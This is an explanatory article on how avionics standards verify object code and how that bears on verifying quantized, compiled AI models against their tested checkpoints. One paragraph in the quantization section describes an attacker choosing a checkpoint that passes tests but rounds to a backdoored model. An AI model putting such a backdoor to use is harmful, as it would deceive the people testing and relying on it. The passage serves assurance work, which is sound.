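# Object-code verification in safety-critical software as a precedent for testing deployed AI models

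## From source code to object code, and from checkpoint to deployed model

Object-code verification means checking the machine-level code that a processor executes, not only the source code that programmers write and review. A compiler translates source code into object code, the instructions for one kind of processor. A linker then joins pieces of object code into executable object code, a file that a computer can load and run. Aviation authorities care about the executable object code because compilers sometimes add instructions that no programmer wrote.

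A trained neural network also goes through a translation. Its developer saves the learned numbers in a checkpoint, usually at 16 or 32 bits per number, and evaluates the model in that form. Before users run the model, somebody often exports it to another format, rounds its numbers to save memory and compiles it for a particular chip. The form the developer evaluates is the reference checkpoint, and the form users run is the deployed artifact.

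In both fields, when engineers test one form of a system and run another, the test supports conclusions about the second form only as strongly as their grounds for believing that the translation preserved the tested behaviour. Those grounds can be strong, weak or missing.

A requirement is a statement of what a program must do, precise enough to check. Verification means showing that the program meets the requirement, by review, analysis, testing or proof. Every test needs an oracle, which is a way to decide whether the output is right. The oracle can be arithmetic for a division routine, or an answer key, a human grader or another model for a chatbot. A backdoor is behaviour that someone has planted in a program or model and that stays hidden until a chosen condition occurs.

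The reference document for airborne software is DO-178C, *Software Considerations in Airborne Systems and Equipment Certification*. RTCA, an American standards association, issued it in December 2011, and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, issued the equivalent ED-12C a month later. Neither body is a regulator, and *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) explains that documents of this kind carry no legal force. Regulators nevertheless cite them as acceptable ways to comply with the law. The US Federal Aviation Administration does so in an advisory circular, *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency does so in *AMC 20-115D* (2017). Both allow a manufacturer to propose another way to comply. A manufacturer that chooses DO-178C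 in the United States must follow it in all applicable respects, including its object-code requirements, which are most demanding for software whose failure would be catastrophic.

### A function on its way to the processor

*Source code to object code traceability*, a page by the testing-tool vendor LDRA, describes the four steps that turn a C program into code the processor can run. A preprocessor strips comments and pastes in shared files. The compiler turns the result into assembly code, a readable notation with one line per machine instruction. An assembler converts that into object code, and a linker combines the object code with libraries. Programs in Ada, a language common in avionics, go through much the same steps without the preprocessor.

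AdaCore's *Source Code to Object Code Traceability Study* (2016) shows the source code and object code of hundreds of small Ada fragments side by side. It covers one version of the Ada compiler that AdaCore sells, with one set of options, for one PowerPC processor. One fragment is a function whose whole body is `return A rem B`, the remainder when A is divided by B. The source has one statement and no decision, but the object code has eight instructions and two paths. The first instruction compares B with −1. If they are equal, the second instruction jumps past the division and the function returns zero. Otherwise, the processor divides, multiplies, subtracts and returns the result.

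The compiler adds the branch to avoid an overflow. A 32-bit integer runs from −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647, so dividing the lowest value by −1 gives a number one too large to store. The remainder after division by −1 is always zero, so the branch can return zero without dividing. A tester who runs the function once, with 83 and 13, executes every source statement but only six of the eight instructions. AdaCore covered the other two by writing a requirement for the hidden branch (for B = −1 the result is 0, whatever A is), adding test cases for it, including one with the lowest integer, and recording on an emulator that every instruction ran. All the tests passed. Where the declared types rule out negative numbers, `rem` compiles without the branch, so the operator alone doesn't show which instructions the processor will receive.

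Compilers also remove structure. Another of AdaCore's fragments contains an `if` that adds two numbers only when a condition holds. The compiled version has no branch, so the processor does the addition every time and then selects which value to keep. In a third fragment, two nested loops repeatedly add the same pair of numbers to a total. The compiler replaced the inner loop's additions with a single multiplication done in advance, leaving an inner loop that only counts.

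Programmers can lose code that they wanted to keep. The following C function contains a safety check in the wrong place:

```c
int read_speed(int *sensor) {
    int v = *sensor;
    if (sensor == 0) return -1;
    return v;
}
```

The first statement reads memory at the address `sensor`, and the second checks, too late, whether that address was zero. GCC, a widely used open-source compiler on which AdaCore's product is also based, may delete such a check during optimization, according to its manual page *Options That Control Optimization*. The optimization relies on the assumption that reading address zero always stops the program, so a program still running cannot have had a zero address. In some environments this assumption is false, and programmers have to switch the optimization off themselves. According to LDRA, an optimizer may also remove code whose only purpose is to guard against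 corrupted memory, because C makes no allowance for such corruption.

None of this breaks the language's rules. C and C++ compilers follow the as-if rule, which permits any change that keeps the program's observable behaviour the same as if the compiler had followed the source literally. Most of the confidence people place in source-level testing depends on this guarantee. But it covers only programs that stay within the language's rules, and only behaviour that the language standard counts as observable, which excludes running time.

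Linking brings in more code. The compiler may turn an assignment between two large records into a call to `memcpy`, a copying routine that the operating system supplies, and that routine then needs certification evidence too. Standard libraries can enter the executable without any mention in the source; AdaCore recommends an option that prevents this, so that engineers name each library explicitly. The linker can also discard functions that nothing calls. With link-time optimization, GCC can treat separately compiled files as one and copy the body of a function from one file into its callers in another. As a result, when a unit test calls a function on its own from a test program, the object code in that program can differ markedly from what the same source produces in the complete system.

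Code can appear or vanish at each step, so examining only the final form can miss errors. In *Object-Oriented Technology Verification Phase 3 Report*, a Boeing study for the FAA, Chilenski and Kurtz (2007) listed all 32 combinations of a function being present or absent at five stages (requirements, design, source code, object code and executable). Thirty combinations indicated a possible error, such as a function in the executable that appears at no earlier stage. Chilenski and Kurtz then compared source, object code and executable as levels for measuring coverage, that is, which parts of the code the tests exercised. Each level had the advantage in four combinations, and none did in the remaining 18. Examining the executable catches what the linker added but is a poor way to notice something that the source contains and the executable has lost.

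### Why the order of addition matters

The processor itself affects the result whenever a program computes with fractions. Computers usually store fractions as floating-point numbers, a binary version of scientific notation with a fixed number of significant digits. When an exact result needs more digits than the format holds, the processor rounds it to a neighbouring value that fits. Each operation is rounded separately, so adding the same numbers in a different grouping can give a different total.

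Regrouping can change the result of a calculation, as in an example from GCC's manual, (x + 2⁵²) − 2⁵². In the common 64-bit format, the numbers just above 2⁵² (about 4.5 quadrillion) are 1 apart, so if x is 0.3, x + 2⁵² rounds to 2⁵² and the result is 0. The algebraically equal expression x + (2⁵² − 2⁵²) gives 0.3. GCC does not regroup C code this way unless the programmer selects an option that allows it. According to the manual, that option violates the language standard.

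Smaller differences arise even without such an option. Some processors can multiply and add in one instruction that rounds once, whereas two separate instructions would round twice. GCC uses the combined instruction by default in its ordinary C mode if the chip supports it. Older x86 floating-point units calculate with 80 bits internally and round to 64 at moments that the manual describes as unpredictable. The same source file can therefore give slightly different numbers on two machines, even if the compiler on each is correct.

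### A network on its way to the user

A trained model consists of its architecture (the arrangement of layers), its hyperparameters (settings that the developers chose before training) and its weights (the numbers that training adjusted). Durand and colleagues explain why this fits badly with DO-178C, under which engineers trace each requirement to the lines of code that implement it and to the tests of those lines. Nobody can trace a requirement to one weight among millions. This also makes translation harder to check. A reviewer can read the eight instructions of the remainder function and explain the extra branch, but cannot tell by reading a network whether changing a number in it from 0.26 to 0.30 is harmless.

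Developers usually train a network in a large Python framework. The first step toward deployment is to export the network as a graph, a list of operations and the connections between them, in a format such as ONNX that other software can load. Some exporters build the graph by running the model on a sample input and recording the operations it performs. If the Python code contains an `if`, these exporters record only the branch that the sample took. The graph may also omit steps outside the network, such as resizing an image. Someone then has to rewrite those steps for the deployed system, and may use a slightly different resizing method.

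Graph optimization then simplifies the list by removing operations that serve only training, computing constant parts in advance and merging neighbouring steps. For example, if one layer multiplies its input by a weight w and the next halves the result and adds 1, an optimizer can replace both with a single layer that multiplies by w/2 and adds 1. The two versions are algebraically equivalent, but in floating point the merged layer may round at different places, so the outputs can differ in their last digits.

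Quantization makes a much larger change, and makes it on purpose. It stores each number with fewer bits by rounding to a small set of values. A language model with 7 billion weights takes about 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 3.5 at 4 bits, which can decide whether it fits on a laptop. In one simple scheme, software takes a group of weights, chooses a step s and stores each weight w as the integer

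q = round(w / s)

When the model runs, it uses s × q in place of the original weight w. If the largest weight in the group is 0.7 and the integers run from −7 to 7, the step s is 0.7 / 7 = 0.1. The weights 0.26 and 0.34 then both get the integer q = 3, from round(2.6) and round(3.4), and the model uses 0.3 for both. Rounding changes each weight in the group by at most half a step, but the two original weights can no longer be told apart from the quantized file.

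That small loss can reverse a decision. For example, suppose a network answers "yes" when 0.26a − 0.34b is greater than zero. For a = 10 and b = 9, the result is 2.6 − 3.06 = −0.46, so the answer is "no". Quantization rounds both weights to 0.3, which changes the result to 3.0 − 2.7 = 0.3 and the answer to "yes". A second checkpoint with the weights swapped, 0.34a − 0.26b, gives 3.4 − 2.34 = 1.06 on the same input, so it answers "yes" before quantization. The two checkpoints disagree on this input but quantize to the same model, so that model can't match the test results of both.

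A real network has many weights, and rounding errors in different places partly cancel, so most quantized models behave much like their checkpoints on most inputs. This similarity is typical but not guaranteed, because quantization has no equivalent of the as-if rule requiring it to preserve the output. Since many checkpoints round to the same quantized model, an attacker can also look for one that behaves well in tests but rounds to a model that does not, so that quantization itself activates the backdoor.

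Some schemes also round the activations, the intermediate values that a network computes for each input. Their range depends on the input, so engineers run a sample of data, called the calibration set, through the model and choose the step based on the activations they observe. With integers from −127 to 127 and a step of 0.05, the largest value the format can hold is 6.35, so an activation of 9 becomes 6.35. If the calibration set produced no activations that large, the engineers will not have seen this error. Two teams that start from the same checkpoint but use different calibration data can end up with different models.

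Finally, a deep learning compiler or a library of routines turns the graph into code for a specific processor. Most of the work in a neural network is adding up long lists of products, and fast code splits each list into blocks that suit the chip's memory and adds them in parallel. Code for another chip uses different blocks and adds the products in a different order, which can change the result because of rounding. In half precision, a 16-bit floating-point format, numbers just above 2,048 are 2 apart. Adding 1 to 2,048 therefore gives 2,048, and so does adding another 1, but adding the two ones first and then 2,048 gives 2,050. Many chips keep their running totals at 32 bits, which makes the discrepancy smaller but does not eliminate it.

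A difference in the last digit usually changes nothing a user could see. It matters when two candidate answers have almost the same score, because the network often just outputs the highest-scoring one. A language model adds each word it outputs to its input before producing the next, so one near-tie resolved differently can alter everything after it.

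## The avionics rule: test the executable and account for code the compiler added

DO-178C has two requirements about object code, which engineers often treat as one. For nearly all airborne software, manufacturers have to run their tests on the executable object code. For the most critical software, they also have to find and verify any code that the compiler or linker added on its own. A program can meet one requirement and fail the other. For example, AdaCore's compiled remainder function gave the right answer for 83 and 13, but that test never executed the branch that the compiler had added.

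Engineers express criticality as a software level, which they assign by assessing what would happen to the aircraft if the software failed. The effect would be catastrophic at Level A, hazardous at B, major at C and minor at D, and at Level E there would be no effect on safety. The tables in Annex A of DO-178C list the objectives that apply at Levels A to D, and none apply to Level E software.

### Tests on the program that will fly

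Avionics engineers write requirements at two levels. A high-level requirement describes what the software must do for the aircraft, such as warning the crew when any tank holds less than 200 kg of fuel. A low-level requirement is detailed enough for a programmer to code from, such as setting a warning flag after three consecutive readings below 200 kg. Table A-6 lists the objectives for testing the executable against both.

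| Table A-6 objective for the executable object code | Software levels |
|---|---|
| 1. It complies with the high-level requirements | A, B, C, D |
| 2. It is robust with respect to the high-level requirements | A, B, C, D |
| 3. It complies with the low-level requirements | A, B, C |
| 4. It is robust with respect to the low-level requirements | A, B, C |
| 5. It is compatible with the target computer | A, B, C, D |

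Robust means the program copes with abnormal inputs, such as a reading of −5 kg from a broken sensor. At Level A, someone other than the developer must check that objectives 3 and 4 are met. At Level B, this independent check is required only for objective 3.

Some faults appear only on the target computer, the processor and board that will go into the aircraft. For example, the program may run out of stack memory, miss a deadline, or do arithmetic that needs wider registers than the chip has. DO-178C lets engineers run many tests on an emulator or a desktop machine if they can account for the differences, but some tests have to run on the target.

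Because the tests examine the compiler's output, a manufacturer does not have to show beforehand that the compiler is trustworthy. Once verification of the software succeeds, "the compiler is considered acceptable for that product", in the standard's words as quoted in Verified Systems International's *RTT-STO Product Whitepaper* (2016). This acceptance is limited to one product because a compiler that translated one program correctly may still mistranslate the next. Tool qualification is a separate, formal process that allows a manufacturer to rely on a tool's output without checking all of it.

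### How much the tests have exercised

This reasoning works only if the tests are thorough, so Table A-7 sets objectives for the tests themselves. Engineers check that every requirement has tests, then measure which parts of the code those tests executed. This measurement, called structural coverage, can reveal missing tests or code that does not correspond to any requirement.

Suppose that an aircraft may deploy its thrust reversers only when at least one main wheel is on the ground and the pilot has pulled a lever. In C, `||` means "or" and `&&` means "and":

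```c
if ((left_down || right_down) && lever) {
    deploy = 1;
}
```

The whole expression in the `if` is a decision, and its three inputs are conditions. Four tests illustrate DO-178C's three coverage measures.

| Test | `left_down` | `right_down` | `lever` | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | false | true | true |
| 2 | false | true | true | true |
| 3 | false | false | true | false |
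| 4 | true | false | false | false |

Level C requires statement coverage, which means that the tests have executed every statement at least once. Test 1 is enough for this because it makes the decision true, which runs the assignment. Level B adds decision coverage, which means that every decision has come out both true and false. Tests 1 and 3 together achieve both kinds of coverage.

Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires tests showing that each condition can independently change the decision's outcome. Tests 1 and 3 differ only in `left_down` and produce different outcomes. Tests 2 and 3 show the same for `right_down`, and tests 1 and 4 for `lever`. A decision with n separate conditions needs at least n + 1 tests, so ten conditions need at least 11, whereas testing every combination would take 1,024.

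Even full MC/DC does not show that the code is correct. Suppose the programmer had left out the inner brackets. C applies `&&` before `||`, so the reversers would deploy whenever the left wheel was down, whether or not the pilot had pulled the lever. Test 4 catches this error. But a tester could have replaced test 4 with false, true, false, which shows the effect of `lever` with only the right wheel down. The four tests would still achieve MC/DC on both the correct and the faulty code, and the faulty code would pass them all.

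### Measuring on source or on object code

DO-178C allows engineers to measure structural coverage on the source code, the object code or the executable object code. The purpose is to find gaps in the tests, and any of the three can do this, though they do not always reveal the same gaps.

Compilers often translate `&&` and `||` into short-circuit code, which evaluates the conditions from left to right and stops as soon as the outcome is settled. The object code then contains one branch for each condition. Some manufacturers had proposed to skip MC/DC on the source and show instead that the tests took every branch in the object code both ways. Chilenski and Kurtz found that this branch coverage is equivalent to MC/DC for decisions with two conditions, but not for decisions shaped like the thrust-reverser example.

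Three tests are enough to take every branch in that example both ways:

- Neither wheel is down. The program never looks at the lever, and the decision is false.
- Only the right wheel is down and the lever is not pulled. The decision is false.
- The left wheel is down and the lever is pulled. The program never looks at the right wheel, and the decision is true.

The right wheel has been both up and down in these tests, but it has never changed the outcome. A program that ignored the right wheel would pass all three. MC/DC requires a fourth test, which would expose the fault.

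Coverage measured on object code also becomes weaker evidence when the compiler removes branches. In the AdaCore fragment where an `if` became a selection between two values, a single test executes every instruction but exercises only one outcome of the source decision. The remainder function has the opposite problem, because a single test covers all of its source but leaves two instructions unexecuted. Engineers who measure coverage on the source therefore have to find out what the object code adds, and those who measure it on the object code have to trace the results back to the source decisions.

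### What counts as added code

DO-178B, the 1992 edition, already contained a rule about code added by the compiler. Manufacturers could measure coverage on the source code unless the software was Level A and the compiler generated object code that was not directly traceable to source statements. In that case, they had to do additional verification on the object code. A reader could take this to mean that measuring coverage on the object code would be enough.

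DO-178C rules out that reading, because the additional verification applies whichever form of the code the engineers used to measure coverage. Morton's 2016 white paper for LDRA, *Object Code Verification and DO-178C Objective A7-9*, prints the two versions side by side. DO-178C also covers code generated by "a compiler, linker, or other means", where DO-178B mentioned only the compiler. In both versions, the purpose is "to establish the correctness of such generated code sequences".

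A note in DO-178C limits the rule to code that adds a branch or a side effect "not immediately apparent at the Source Code level". A side effect is a change that outlasts the calculation, such as a write to memory. One line of source normally becomes several instructions, most of which just load values, calculate or store results. Because of this limit, engineers don't need to justify each of these separately. They look for jumps, calls and memory writes that a reader of the source would not expect.

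DO-178C also added the rule to the Annex A tables, as objective 9 of Table A-7, for Level A only. In DO-178B it had appeared only in the body text. According to Morton, the committee added the entry because some companies had resisted the requirement. The listing matters in practice because the FAA's *AC 20-115D* (2017) directs applicants to satisfy the objectives that Annex A lists for their software level.

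Pothon (2012), in *DO-178C/ED-12C versus DO-178B/ED-12B*, lists the entry among the "hidden objectives" that the revision made explicit, and reports that the committee meant to improve the standard "without raising the bar". The committee also reclassified object code, which DO-178B had treated as a product of the coding stage even though that stage included no compiling. DO-178C makes it an intermediate product of integration, the stage at which engineers compile, link and load the program, and adds a detailed examination of the compiler's warnings. Pothon notes that object code is still missing from the list of items a project must keep as records.

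Chilenski and Kurtz argued in 2007 that programs in object-oriented languages such as Java and C++ need tracing from source to object code at Levels B and C, not only at Level A. One of their examples is Java's `finally` block, which holds code that must run however a function ends. The programmer writes the block once, and the compiler inserts either a copy of it or a call to it at every exit. The compiled program thus has decisions and statements that do not appear in the source, and developers must measure test coverage of decisions and statements at Levels B and C. DO-178C nevertheless kept objective 9 at Level A.

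### A bounds check, from discovery to verification

The DO-178C note gives one example of untraceable code, the array-bound check. An array is a numbered row of values, and a program that writes past its end can overwrite something else in memory. Ada compilers guard against this by default. Suppose that an aircraft has four fuel tanks, numbered 1 to 4, and that the program stores a reading with this statement:

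```ada
Fuel (Tank) := Reading;
```

If each reading takes four bytes, a compiler might produce something like the following, written here in words instead of real instructions:

```
t = Tank - 1
if t > 3 (as an unsigned number), go to range_error
store Reading at (start of Fuel) + 4 * t
```

Unsigned numbers have no negative values. If `Tank` is 0, subtracting 1 gives the bit pattern for −1, which a 32-bit processor reads as 4,294,967,295 when it treats the number as unsigned. That is greater than 3, so one branch catches array indexes that are too low as well as those that are too high.

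An engineer finds the check by reading the assembly code next to the source and noticing a conditional jump under a statement that contains no `if`. The engineer then writes down what the added code is for. Here the requirement could be that when `Tank` is outside 1 to 4, the program must leave memory unchanged and go to the error routine.

The engineer then verifies what Morton calls the form and function of the code. The limit in the comparison has to match the array, so it should be 3 for four elements counted from zero. The comparison also has to use the variable that selects the element, because a check on the wrong variable would look much the same in a listing but would not protect the array.

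Tests with `Tank` set to 1 and 4 show that the check lets valid values through, and tests with 0 and 5 show that it stops invalid ones. But if the design keeps `Tank` within range, the tests with 0 and 5 can't be run in the finished program, because no input to the aircraft's system can produce either number. Morton prefers the design to make the error path unreachable. The engineer can still call the function with a bad value from a separate test program, or verify the branch by review or analysis. The rule requires evidence that the added code is correct, but the normal tests don't have to execute it.

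With AdaCore's compiler, a program that raises an exception calls a "last chance handler" that the customer supplies. This handler must end or suspend the running thread, so the engineers have to decide whether the aircraft can tolerate losing that thread in flight. They may prefer to switch the checks off, which removes the added branches and the work of verifying them. But this also removes the protection, so they need other evidence that no index ever goes out of range.

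### Where to look for added code

A large avionics program can contain many thousands of statements, and finding the code the compiler added takes more work than verifying any one piece of it. The regulators' most specific advice on finding this code is in CAST-12, *Guidelines for Approving Source Code to Object Code Traceability*, a December 2002 position paper from the Certification Authorities Software Team (CAST), an international group of certification officials.

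In a passage that Morton quotes, CAST-12 accepts a manual comparison of the complete program. Engineers may use an assembly listing, which is much easier to read than object code. They read it next to the source and look for code that the source statements don't need. The certification authority then examines the results and some representative pairs of source and object code to check that the engineers found the added code and that it works correctly.

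CAST-12 never had much official standing, and it now has none. The FAA's page *Certification Authorities Software Team (CAST)* describes the group's papers as neither policy nor guidance. The group has been inactive since October 2016, and the FAA has removed the links to its papers. Engineers still use the approach, partly because DO-248C, the explanatory companion to DO-178C, contains similar advice.

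DO-248C describes two ways to do the analysis. Engineers can compile samples that represent every kind of statement in their program and study what the compiler does with them. The certification authority should agree to the choice of samples, and the link map, which lists what the linker put into the executable, should be checked for unexpected libraries. Alternatively, engineers can examine the object code of the actual program. According to a passage quoted by the testing-tool vendor Rapita Systems, the analysis "is intensive and should be thorough", and must account for optimization and the compiler's option switches.

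### Sampling the language

AdaCore's study of its GNAT Pro 7.4.3 compiler is a large example of the sampling approach. The company went through the Ada reference manual section by section and wrote a sample for each feature that its coding rules allowed. It compiled 344 samples, inspected the assembly code of each, and classified it as directly traceable or untraceable. Code was traceable if its structure was equivalent to the source's, in which case measuring coverage on the source would be enough. The inspectors looked especially for unexpected jumps and calls to outside routines.

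AdaCore ran 48 additional verifications on the untraceable code, and the compiled code passed every test. The verification for the remainder function was typical. The study also lists the hidden calls to routines such as `memcpy`.

The verification of `mod`, another remainder operator, contains an instructive mistake. In Ada, the result of `rem` takes the sign of the first number and the result of `mod` takes the sign of the second, so 83 `rem` −13 is 5 but 83 `mod` −13 is −8. The statement `return A mod B` compiles to 22 instructions with four conditional branches. AdaCore wrote five requirements and six tests for it, and the tests executed all 22 instructions. One of the requirements, for x at least 0 and y below −1, reads:

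x mod y = y − (x mod −y)

For 83 and −13, the requirement's formula gives −13 − 5 = −18, which cannot be a remainder after division by 13. The minus sign after y should be a plus. The compiled code returns −8, and the test passes because its author calculated the expected value separately. The code and the test are right but the requirement is wrong, so the pass did not show that the code met the requirement as written. A reviewer comparing the test with the requirement might have noticed the error.

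AdaCore's conclusion also depends on the samples being representative. Only 11 of the 344 samples combine several language features, for example by nesting an `if` inside a loop. AdaCore found no new kinds of untraceable code in those 11, but real programs contain far more combinations. The study shows that context can matter, because the compiler handles some array initializations and `case` statements differently depending on the values in them. In *source code to object code tracetability*, a 2013 exchange on a GCC mailing list, an engineer asked whether an `if` followed by a loop needed its own sample. The reply was that some source constructs can disappear entirely at a higher optimization setting.

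The result holds only for a narrowly defined compiler configuration. AdaCore specifies the exact version line the compiler prints, including the build date, along with the processor family, run-time library and options. The options include a modest level of optimization and one that suppresses all of Ada's built-in checks. If a customer turned the checks back on, the compiler would add bounds checks like the one for the fuel tanks, and the study's conclusions would no longer cover the program. AdaCore published the document as an example and warns against using it unchanged to certify a critical system.

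Another project with the same compiler, options and coding rules can reuse a sampling study, provided that its engineers check that their program uses nothing outside the samples. A new compiler version requires a new analysis. Morton reports that companies often cite this as a reason not to update, even when the old compiler has known problems.

### Comparing the whole program

Brauer, Dahlweid and Peleska (2015) took the other approach in *Tool-Supported Structural Coverage Analysis for DO-178C Compliant Software*. Their tool, RTT-STO, analyses the source and object code of the actual C program, so nobody has to assume that a sample was representative. They developed it to help verify an Airbus avionic control system, and report that the certification authorities accepted the associated workflow for Level A.

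The tool works by comparing the control-flow graphs of the source and the object code. A control-flow graph shows a program as blocks of instructions that always run together, with arrows for the possible jumps between them. An ordinary `if` with an `else` has the same shape in both graphs, where one block splits into two paths and the paths later rejoin. The tool tries to prove that the two graphs match in this way. For a function like AdaCore's remainder example, the proof would fail because the source has a single block and the object code has a split, and an engineer would then know where to look.

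Matching graphs are not enough, because a block in the right place can still do the wrong thing. Verified Systems International, the company that sells RTT-STO, describes three further analyses:

- The tool looks for hidden calls to library functions. In one case, it found that the compiler had turned a 64-bit division into a call to a routine named `__gh_udiv64`, because the 32-bit PowerPC processor could not do the division in one instruction. The routine had branches of its own, which the source did not show.
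- It checks that each variable gets the amount of memory that its type requires.
- It traces every write to memory back to a statement in the source.

The last of these addresses a weakness of ordinary testing. A test compares outputs with expected values but rarely checks that the rest of memory is unchanged. If a faulty compiler inserted a write to an unrelated address, the program could pass all its tests and fail much later.

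RTT-STO reports "FAIL" whenever it cannot prove that an item is correct. This produces false alarms, but it means that a person reviews the uncertain cases. The vendor says the tool automatically proves more than 90% of memory accesses correct in typical projects. At 90%, engineers would still have to examine 2,000 accesses in a program with 20,000. The proofs also rely on control-flow graphs that other software extracts from the source and object code, so an extraction error could invalidate them. None of the four analyses shows that the arithmetic inside a block is right, so the requirements-based tests still have to check it.

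This evidence is also tied to a particular compiler. Before the analysis, the engineers choose the compiler from the tool's list of supported compilers and enter the project's build options. The result applies to one build of one program and, unlike AdaCore's study, provides no evidence about the next program. If the source, the options or the compiler changes, the engineers have to repeat the analysis, but most of the repetition is automatic and takes much less work than another manual inspection.

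### The space standard's rule

European space projects follow a different rule, set out in ECSS-E-ST-40C, a standard from the European Cooperation for Space Standardization. Huber (2020), in *Traceability from specification to source code?*, quotes the clause in a mailing-list discussion about RTEMS, an open-source operating system for spacecraft and other embedded computers. If a supplier cannot verify traceability between source and object code, for example because of compiler optimization, it must perform additional coverage analysis on the object code. The required coverage is 100% for criticality category A, the highest of four, and the clause sets no figure for categories B, C and D.

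DO-178C requires evidence that the added code is correct, whereas this clause requires tests that reach all of the object code. For the remainder function, the space rule would have required a test with −1, the only value that reaches the last two instructions. The rule would be harder to apply to the fuel-tank check, whose error path may be unreachable in the finished program. Complete instruction coverage also would not establish that each instruction did the right thing, a limit the thrust-reverser tests showed for source code. Huber's project was aiming for a lower category than A, so it did not have to trace its source code to object code.

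## The draft aviation rules for trained models

DO-178C was written for programs that people design line by line, and some of its checks, such as structural coverage, lose their meaning for a neural network. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, engineers at three aerospace manufacturers, explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises every neuron to some degree, so a single test case can reach 100% coverage.

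Two sets of rules are meant to fill the gap. A joint committee of EUROCAE and SAE International, an American standards body, is drafting a standard called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. EASA published Issue 02 of its concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, in March 2024 as an early view of what it may expect from manufacturers. Neither document is binding. The levels in the concept paper's title describe the role of the AI (Level 1 assists a person, Level 2 works in a team with one) and are unrelated to software levels A to E.

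### The W-shaped life cycle

Engineers often draw the development of an aircraft system as a V. The left arm runs down from requirements through design to code, and the right arm runs up through tests of larger and larger parts. In 2020, EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops neural networks for aircraft, adapted the drawing to machine learning. Their follow-up report, *CoDANN II* (2021), reprints the adapted drawing, which has two Vs side by side to form a W.

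In the first V, engineers write requirements for the network, prepare the data, train the network and verify the reference checkpoint. In the second, they turn the checkpoint into a version that runs on the aircraft's computer, verify the result and integrate it with the sensors and the rest of the system. EASA calls the checkpoint the "trained model" and the deployed artifact the "inference model". The verified checkpoint is the middle peak of the W, so a developer who evaluates only the checkpoint has completed only the first V.

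Both Vs cover more than the network. The draft standard defines a machine learning constituent as one or more models together with the data processing they need to run, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides that the committee presented to the FAA. Engineers therefore also verify steps outside the network, such as image resizing.

Engineers may divide a constituent among several pieces of software and hardware and develop each piece under its usual standard, such as DO-178C. Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that checking each piece separately cannot establish whether the implemented model is faithful to the trained one. For example, if a network runs partly on a processor and partly on an accelerator chip, each piece can meet its specification while their small errors add up to an unacceptable one. Engineers therefore have to check fidelity with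 the pieces working together.

### The description that links the two Vs

The machine learning model description ends the first V and begins the second. It specifies the finished network independently of the framework that trained it. Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, describe it as a graph of operations and the data that flows between them. It leaves out details that matter only during training, such as the learning rate. It must unambiguously define every operation and the rules for combining them.

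Ada's `rem` and `mod` operators can give different remainders for the same two numbers. If a model's description called an operation only "remainder", two programmers could build different models from it and both claim to have followed it.

ONNX is an obvious candidate for the description because most training frameworks can export to it. But Valot and colleagues found that ONNX's definitions of some operations lack critical details, and that the format does not define what happens when a result is too large for its number type. A signed 8-bit integer runs from −128 to 127, so adding 1 to 127 might give −128 on a chip that wraps around and 127 on one that stops at the limit. A working group called SONNX has started work on a stricter profile of ONNX for safety-related systems.

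*Formal description of ML models for unambiguous implementation* (2023) explains that the draft standard's main aim for the second V is semantics preservation. If manufacturers can show that the deployed artifact preserves the semantics of the checkpoint, they do not have to repeat all the verification from the first V. The draft does not specify how they should show this, or whether "semantics" means the exact numbers or only the resulting decision, such as the class assigned to an image.

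A manufacturer could repeat all the tests on the target computer. It could also reproduce the training framework's arithmetic exactly, so that both models give identical outputs, but that is expensive and the work applies to only one version of the framework. Airbus Helicopters has tried an intermediate method that relies on error margins.

### EASA's twelve implementation objectives

The concept paper is more specific about the second V. It sets twelve objectives, given here in shortened form.

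| Objective | What the manufacturer should do |
|---|---|
| IMP-01 | Write the requirements for implementation, including how far the deployed artifact's outputs may differ from the checkpoint's |
| IMP-02 | Validate these requirements and the model description |
| IMP-03 | Pass on any new requirements to the system engineers and the safety assessment |
| IMP-04 | Identify every conversion and optimization after training, validate its effect on behaviour and performance, and identify the tools and hardware it needs |
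| IMP-05 | Develop the software and hardware under suitable assurance processes |
| IMP-06 | Verify that no transformation has adversely altered the model's defined properties |
| IMP-07 | Assess the differences between the training platform and the platform used to verify the deployed artifact |
| IMP-08 | Measure the deployed artifact's performance on the test data |
| IMP-09 | Verify its stability under small disturbances, such as sensor noise |
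| IMP-10 | Verify its robustness in adverse conditions, such as snow or fog |
| IMP-11 | Test it against the requirements once it is part of the constituent |
| IMP-12 | Confirm that the verification is complete |

For software, IMP-05 refers to AMC 20-115D and, through it, to DO-178C, so the program that runs the network has to pass tests on its executable object code like any other program. For hardware, EASA expects to need new guidance on graphics processors and other AI accelerators, partly because their internal timing can vary in ways that the existing guidance does not address.

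IMP-07 does not apply if the manufacturer verifies all the model's properties on the target computer. This is similar to how DO-178C treats emulators. IMP-11 requires some tests to run on the target computer and some to run with representative connections to the sensors.

A model can pass IMP-08 and still fail IMP-06, though the two checks can look the same. Suppose a checkpoint and the deployed artifact each classify 950 of 1,000 test images correctly. They could still disagree on 100 images, if the deployed artifact corrected all 50 of the checkpoint's mistakes but made 50 new ones. The accuracy would be the same, but if the new mistakes were all on images of runways in fog, the model would have lost a property that matters. For IMP-06, EASA expects manufacturers to start by listing the properties they want to preserve. It expects that they will then need specialized techniques such as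 formal methods, which use mathematical proof.

Valot and colleagues object that IMP-08 relies on the test set, which may be neither sufficient nor appropriate for checking an implementation. Data scientists choose test images to represent the conditions in which the model will operate. The inputs that cause the largest rounding errors may look quite different, and data scientists have no reason to include them.

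### When a conversion or optimization changes the model

Under IMP-04, EASA treats conversion and optimization separately. Conversion means removing the parts of the graph used only for training and saving the model in another format. Manufacturers should list each step, confirm that they foresee no effect on the model's behaviour, and describe the tools along with any assumptions and limitations. This confirmation is only a prediction, so the actual check comes under IMP-06.

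Optimization adapts the model to the target computer's resources. During implementation, EASA allows only optimizations that do not affect the model's behaviour or performance. If an optimization would change either, the manufacturer should feed it back into the first V, so that the verification there covers the altered model. A quantized network that behaves differently should therefore be verified as a new model.

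But EASA's list of allowable optimizations includes the choice of arithmetic, such as fixed-point arithmetic. Fixed-point formats store fractions as scaled integers, and rounding to them usually changes the outputs at least slightly. The concept paper resolves this conflict by allowing a manufacturer to disregard changes that stay within the tolerances from IMP-01.

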